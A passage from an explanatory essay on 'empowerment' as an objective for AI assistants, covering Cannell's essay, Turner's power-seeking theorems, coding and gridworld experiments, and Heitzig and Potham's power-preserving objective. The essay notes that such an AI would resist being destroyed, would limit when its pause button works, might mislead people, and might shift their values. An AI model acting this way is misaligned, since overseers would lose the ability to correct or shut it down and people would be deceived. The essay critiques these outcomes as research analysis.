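An assistant could get the hiker a handcycle without estimating how much they care about the hills. It would only have to know that they could do more with the handcycle than without it. In his 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, the blogger Jacob Cannell argued that even a very powerful AI could help people this way. He wrote that it "simply needs to empower us" and would not need a detailed model of people's values.

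### Options instead of values

Cannell's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final aims have reasons to want the same means. Someone who hopes to write an opera and someone who hopes to settle on Mars would both benefit from health, knowledge and money. An AI that planned far enough ahead could therefore help either person without knowing their goal. It would predict possible futures, estimate how much influence the person would have in each, and steer towards those where they had the most.

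Cannell thought giving people control was safer than learning their long-term values, because values change. Errors in a forecast of what someone will want grow over time, and a powerful AI that acted on a wrong forecast might make the error permanent. If he is right, the AI would not have to choose between how much the hiker valued the hills before the injury and how much they valued them two years later, because a way of getting uphill would be useful in both cases.

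The "almost" in Cannell's title is an exception for short-term values. Someone who spends $100 on a good dinner goes home with less money and no more influence, so an AI that aimed only to increase people's options would always advise against the dinner. Cannell suggested that the AI learn people's values in the usual way for such choices, and rely on empowerment for the distant future. He expected short-term values to be easier to learn. But most of an ordinary assistant's work is short-term. Most of what it could do for the hiker concerns next Saturday or next summer, and the hiker's behaviour reveals little about how much they want to be on the ridge then.

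Cannell also argued that an altruistic AI would differ from a selfish one mainly in whose influence it tried to increase, so working out how to build one would solve most of the problem of building the other. He admitted that the two would behave alike at first and be hard to tell apart, because an AI that aims to help people later also benefits from gaining influence now.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

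Cannell relied on what he called convergence theorems. The best-known results of this kind come from Alex Turner, who helped propose shard theory, and his colleagues. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), they proved that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is the best plan for most reward functions.

A small example shows why. Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to a single ending, or go right and then choose among three other endings. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways, and the best ending is on the right in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues' proof also rearranges rewards. For each assignment that makes left best, swapping some of the rewards gives another that makes right best, so right must be best at least half the time. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the bound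 to three-quarters for one small environment, and suggests that in a game like Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately.

These results concern the best possible plans, which a trained AI may not follow. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), deals with trained systems in a separate chapter. The theorems also count reward functions without weighting them by how many people hold each one. People's values aren't assigned at random, so people might have more or less in common than the count implies.

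For Cannell's purposes, the main difficulty is that a choice can be best for most reward functions but terrible for the person an AI is helping. In the example, an AI that goes right on someone's behalf does well by three-quarters of the people it might be helping, but prevents the other quarter from getting the ending they wanted most.

Cannell's claim is stronger than the theorems. He wrote that as people give more weight to the distant future, the plan that maximises their power and the plan that maximises what they value become the same. Turner and colleagues showed that good plans often keep options open, but did not show that this is enough to make a plan good. Cannell stated his claim as an approximate equation, without proof, and accepted that it fails for some people, such as those who want to die.

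### Early experiments

In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues built an assistant that helped people play Lunar Lander, the game in which Reddy's participants kept crashing. They trained it on a mixture of the game's reward and the player's empowerment. When the mixture was suitable, the assistant steadied the spacecraft and players landed more often. When empowerment had too much weight, the assistant kept the spacecraft hovering and stopped the player from landing, because a spacecraft in the air can still go almost anywhere.

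Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021) trained an assistant to increase the number of situations that another agent could reach, without telling it what that agent wanted. The assistant opened a door for the agent and moved aside to let the agent reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the tunnel, since an agent in a tunnel has few places to go. In a game of tag, it protected the agent better than an assistant trained with direct supervision.

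Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) made the objective easier to learn by switching to effective empowerment, which is much easier to estimate. It measures how much information a person's actions carry about the future given how they normally behave, rather than the most they could carry. But this means the measure again depends on the person's habits. If the hiker goes to choir practice every Thursday, their choice on Thursdays carries no information, so their effective empowerment that evening is zero, even if there is a handcycle in the hall and the road to the hills is clear.

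### Completing only the obvious

All of these assistants worked in simple grids or games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Coding assistants often start well but write too much, so the programmer accepts a large block of code and then has to fix the part based on a wrong guess. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would stop before it had to guess.

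The researchers took finished programs, cut each one at a random point, and used a language model to estimate the probability of the text after the cut. They then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four tokens, which are words or pieces of words, have probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 50%. The total probability is 94% after two tokens, 85% after three and 42% after four. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The language model was given the code before the cut but not the problem the program was meant to solve, so a step counted as obvious only if it was predictable from that code.

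This relates to empowerment because a choice everyone can predict carries little information about the rest of the program. An assistant that writes the predictable parts brings the programmer sooner to a choice that might matter. But an unpredictable choice may not matter either. A programmer can call a variable "total" or "result", and the program will run the same way. Ellis and colleagues describe their estimate as rough but say it works well for deciding where to stop.

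The training data were 4,138 programming puzzles, each with one attempted solution by a language model, which was not always correct. For the main test, Google's Gemma 3 model played the part of the programmer on 554 new problems. It accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues trained three different models as assistants and compared them with several alternatives:

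| Alternative assistant | When it stopped |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | Whenever it chose |
| Untrained model with a cap | After 10 or 20 tokens |
| Model trained on fixed lengths | After about 10 or 20 tokens |
| Model trained on random lengths | After 1 to 30 tokens |

Comparing the models in the last two rows is most useful because they learned from the same programs and differed only in where they learned to stop. The empowering assistants led to more correct programs than any alternative. With a small Llama model as the assistant, the success rate was more than double that of the best alternative. The empowering assistants improved on one alternative trained on the same programs by an average of 192%.

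They also did best on a score that takes the programmer's effort into account. A correct program loses a little credit for each token the programmer reads and five times as much for each token they write. For example, a correct program would score 0.86 if the programmer read 500 tokens and wrote 200.

Ellis and colleagues then ran a study in which 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems. The participants spent 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which.

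| Measure | Empowering assistant | Untrained model, capped at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

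The 78% preference comes from 14 of 18 people. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The difference in relevance was not significant. People accepted a larger share of the empowering assistant's suggestions, but it made fewer, so the number accepted works out to about 17 per person, compared with about 21 for the other assistant. They also deleted less accepted text in total with the empowering assistant, but if accepted suggestions were of average length, they deleted a larger share of it, about 22% compared with 16%.

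So people liked an assistant that interrupted them less and wrote less at a time. It is less clear that they liked it because it empowered them. The assistant it was compared with had no training on the puzzles, and the study did not include one trained to stop after a fixed length. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulation. The setting favoured in a pilot study let the assistant keep writing until the total probability fell to about 6%, compared with about 80% in the main simulated test. At 6%, the assistant writes a good deal of text that is far from obvious.

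Ellis and colleagues suggest that other assistants could use the same rule, acting on a person's behalf whenever they can predict what the person would do. Such an assistant would book the hiker's place at choir practice and let them decide about any trip to the ridge. That would spare them some administration without pushing them either way. But after two years, the hiker's choir attendance is predictable because they have adapted, and the assistant would do nothing to make the ridge accessible.

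### Saving and spending

Spending money raises the same problem as the hovering spacecraft. In the comments on Cannell's essay, Charlie Steiner and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that an AI that wants people to have resources would not want them to spend any. If the hiker had saved £500 for a weekend in the hills, the AI would advise the hiker to keep it, and would give the same advice the following year.

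Cannell agreed that empowerment favours saving. He suggested using learned values for the short term and adjusting how heavily the AI discounts the future to match how people weigh now against later. He thought the spacecraft hovered because the game was too short. If the spacecraft had limited fuel and its pilot had years of work to do on the ground, landing would give the pilot more options in the long run. Another commenter replied that somebody still has to decide how far ahead the AI should look, because it will hover if it doesn't look far enough and hoard if it looks too far.

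Byrnes went further, arguing that an AI whose goal is always to give people options later will never have a reason to let them use those options now, so people would never get to use them. Cannell replied that designers could fix a date. An AI built to maximise people's power in 2048 would be indifferent to how they used it in 2049. This removes the incentive to hoard power for ever, but everyone would have to live frugally until 2048, except where the AI's model of their short-term values allowed otherwise.

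People also sometimes want to give up options. A commenter mentioned tourists who board a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. The protest depends on the protester being unable to leave, so an assistant that kept loosening the rope would not be helping. Cannell answered that many such cases exchange one kind of influence for another, since the submarine trip makes a good story to tell friends. That explanation of why people go is strained, and it would not cover someone who makes a promise and wants to be unable to break it.

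The hardest case in the exchange was someone who decides to die after a very long life. Cannell argued that a well-designed AI would still prevent suicide, because most suicidal people would rather stop suffering than die. Another commenter pointed out that several countries permit euthanasia. Cannell may be right about most suicidal people, but his argument relies on a claim about what they value, and his approach was meant to make such claims unnecessary.

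### Making people want power

Byrnes also worried that the AI might change people. He compared two plans. In one, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to the person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday making the person want power more, and from Tuesday they gather more resources themselves. The second plan could leave them more empowered for the rest of their life, and Byrnes did not see how the formula would rule it out. Steiner compared values to rivers that all run into the same ocean. An AI that pushed everyone towards wanting power would leave them with similar values, whatever they had cared about at the start.

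Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people could more easily create wealth for them than turn them into people who could create it. He added that the AI would have to preserve their identity, because replacing someone with a different person does not empower them. He also thought that most human values, including curiosity, fun and the wish for status, grew out of a drive for influence, so an AI that served this drive would leave most of them unchanged.

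The first answer is a guess about what would take the least effort, and Cannell himself wrote that persuading people to become more powerful would be easy early on. He also acknowledged that the AI might try to make people more patient. The answer about identity helps only if identity includes what a person cares about. The designers would then have to tell the AI which of the person's values it must not change, so the AI would need to know those values. Byrnes replied to the answer about fun that people want fun for its own sake, whatever its evolutionary origin, and start seeking it long before they could know that it might be useful.

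The hiker's case is a milder version of Byrnes's. If the hiker loves an inexpensive choir that meets in one hall on one evening, an empowering AI would have some reason to interest them in something with more possibilities. It could do this without brainwashing anyone, just by mentioning the choir less often.

### Influence that nobody wants

A person can also have a lot of influence over things they don't care about. For example, the switches on the toggle board that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed don't help achieve any goal. One commenter on Cannell's essay imagined a more extreme case, in which the AI puts a person in front of a box, scrambles whatever they type, and lets the scrambled message determine the fate of the universe. With ten letters, the person could choose among 26¹⁰ futures, which is 47 bits of empowerment. But they wouldn't know which letters led to which future, so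 they might as well type at random.

Cannell had noticed a related flaw. Some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone with an internet connection control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive measure would count the money as already under their control. He thought a practical version would have to count only what a person could feasibly work out how to do. That would also rule out the scrambling box, but not the toggle board, whose switches anyone can understand.

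Conversely, empowerment gives no weight to things people care about but can't influence, such as a canyon they never plan to visit, whereas a learner with a controllability prior would only underestimate how much they care.

### When helping one person harms another

Most of this work concerns one assistant and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a goal square in five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. Whenever one of them reached a goal, a new one appeared elsewhere. The assistant helped the user either by maximising the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps or by inferring the user's goal and acting on it.

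They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less effective empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
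| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some of these assistants blocked the bystander for no reason. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stayed on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Another never moved a box that had trapped the bystander in a corner, because moving it would not have helped the user. The goal-inferring assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander moved near the user.

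The lower rates are hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues count any loss relative to a random assistant, however small. An assistant that had no systematic effect on the bystander would still leave them slightly worse off than a random one would in about half of the layouts. A rate of 43% or 56% could therefore mean very little, but the 96% rate is clearly not due to chance.

For the two most capable kinds of assistant, the bystander did much better when the assistant maximised empowerment than when it tried to work out what the user wanted. This is some evidence for Cannell's side. But Yang and colleagues trace the difference in the last row to a detail of their method. The assistant estimated the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it planned around the bystander's movements instead of stopping them. The result might have changed under another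 assumption.

Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do.

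The same thing could happen to the hiker's neighbours. If a town has one handcycle to lend, an assistant designed to keep the hiker's options open would reserve it for every Saturday of the summer. The hiker might use it twice, while a neighbour who had been looking forward to a Saturday ride would never find it free.

### An objective for preserving human power

Heitzig and Potham designed their August 2026 objective to deal with several of these problems. It uses individual power, the measure based on how reliably a person could attain each goal on a list. The AI is not supposed to guess which of these goals the person has. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal, already had this rule.

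To combine the power of different people, Heitzig and Potham use the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

where I is one person's individual power in bits, the sum runs over all the people, and ξ (xi) sets how much the AI should dislike inequality. Suppose ξ is 1, the hiker has 1 bit and a neighbour has 3, so that P is 0.68. Giving the neighbour another bit raises P by 0.15, while giving the hiker another bit raises it by 0.74. An assistant with this objective would have a reason not to reserve the town's handcycle for someone who already had plenty of other things to do.

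The formula also protects a person's last remaining choice. If ξ is 3, no gain to seven people who have 1 bit each can make up for taking away an eighth person's only bit. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may look extreme and defend it by comparing it to minimal individual rights.

The objective favours limiting the number of options, because Heitzig and Potham assume that people are more likely to pick the wrong option when there are more of them. An AI that maximised empowerment would instead give people as many options as possible. Suppose someone picks the option they want about 95% of the time when there are two. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, the best menu for this person has about 19 options and gives them 2.40 bits of power, while a menu of 100 gives them only 1.51. A limited menu seems more sensible than endless choice, although with 19 options the person would get the one they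 wanted only about 53% of the time.

For the same reason, the AI would sometimes ask people to confirm an order. In one example from the paper, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and each delay discounts the outcome by 1%. Asking once more raises their discounted chance of getting what they want from 89.1% to 96.4%. Asking a third time lowers it slightly because of the added delay. The AI would also make binding commitments about how it will respond to people, because they can plan better if they know what it will do.

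Other consequences are less welcome. The AI would usually let people pause it, but it would usually stop them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help for good. In one calculation, where the AI's help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100, the AI keeps the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. That is an odd limit for a system meant to give people control. The AI might also mislead people about one another's intentions if this would help them coordinate, and it might gain more power from its research than people did if they could not understand the findings.

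Heitzig and Potham point out that these things happen only when they increase people's power as the formula measures it, so it is unclear whether they are faults. They still propose some safeguards. The AI should favour better actions without always taking the best one, because the measure will certainly miss something. Designers could also have the AI assume that it may break down at any time, which would give it a reason not to make people depend on it. So far, only proofs and small worked examples support the objective, and the experiments are still to come.

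### Feeling capable and being capable

Reliance is already an issue with existing chatbots. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and July 2025, participants kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work.

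Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their lives. They described getting tasks done, thinking more clearly, managing their emotions and dealing with other people. Fewer said that AI had helped them deal with institutions, and most felt no more able to influence society, including how AI would affect it.

This feeling seemed to matter more to them than whether the chatbot was right. One business owner asked her chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do it herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her leave a religious cult and fulfil more of her potential.

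People with unstable lives and little other support gained the most. One woman who had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends used a chatbot as a trainer, a nutritionist and a "big sister". A young man who said he had grown up feeling in charge of his life noticed no change. People who doubted themselves sometimes came to think less of their own work. One kept asking for new versions of an email and then blamed herself for the wasted time.

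Beacock and colleagues separate what people felt from what they could do. Some participants described concrete results, such as a pay rise or a repaired door. But a musician thought the effect was so strong because AI offers "the type of reassurance that we need", and a man who used it for data analysis had to stop himself from asking it to do a simple sum. An AI trained to make people report more control could succeed by reassuring them. If people come to value what they think they can influence, the AI might change what they want without changing what they can do.

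The study can't show how common any of this is. It recruited daily users, so it left out anyone who had tried a chatbot and stopped using it, and it had no comparison group. Several of the researchers work for Google, which paid for the study and sells one of the chatbots. A better test of whether an assistant has given people control would be to take the assistant away for a week and see what they can still do.

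### Who writes the list of goals?

An AI that follows Heitzig and Potham's objective avoids part of the problem of adapted values. Individual power depends on how far the hiker would get if they tried to reach the ridge, so it does not fall when they stop wanting to. An assistant with this objective would have as much reason to find a handcycle two years after the injury as in the first month, even if the hiker had stopped complaining.

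The AI still has to know how the hiker would behave if they wanted to reach the ridge, which is hard to learn from someone who has stopped trying. If the AI assumes the hiker would give up at the first gate, it will conclude that a handcycle adds little to their power.

A larger part of the problem shifts to deciding what counts as a goal. Suppose a charity again offers the hiker either a handcycle or singing lessons, and the hiker can already attain eight goals for certain, which is 3 bits of power. If the list counts each of 40 trails as a goal, and the handcycle gives the hiker an 80% chance of completing any of them, it raises their power to 5.07 bits. If singing well counts as one goal, the lessons raise it only to 3.17. If the list instead has one entry for getting into the hills and one for each of 30 pieces of music, the handcycle raises the hiker's power to 3.11 bits and the lessons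 raise it to 5.25. The recommendation switches from the handcycle to the lessons, though only the list has changed.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list can distort the measure in this way, and that someone could manipulate it. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But whoever designs the AI's model of the world then decides which states count as different, and the measure will favour the lessons if the model distinguishes more pieces of music than trails.

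They also suggest a compromise, in which the AI gradually learns which goals people have and gives those more weight. This would stop it from spending the charity's money on things the hiker has never cared about. But it would learn the weights from what the hiker says and does, so two years after the injury it would give the hills less weight. An AI with fixed, equal weights ignores adaptation along with everything else particular to the hiker. The more the AI learns about the hiker, the more it has to decide whether the hiker's earlier or later valuation should count.

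The general list that Heitzig and Potham hope to get from language models seems a reasonable compromise for the hiker. One person's injury can't remove hill walking from the list, because so many other people write about it. The list would offer less protection to people like the wife brought up to obey her husband if nearly everyone around her had learned to want as little as she did.
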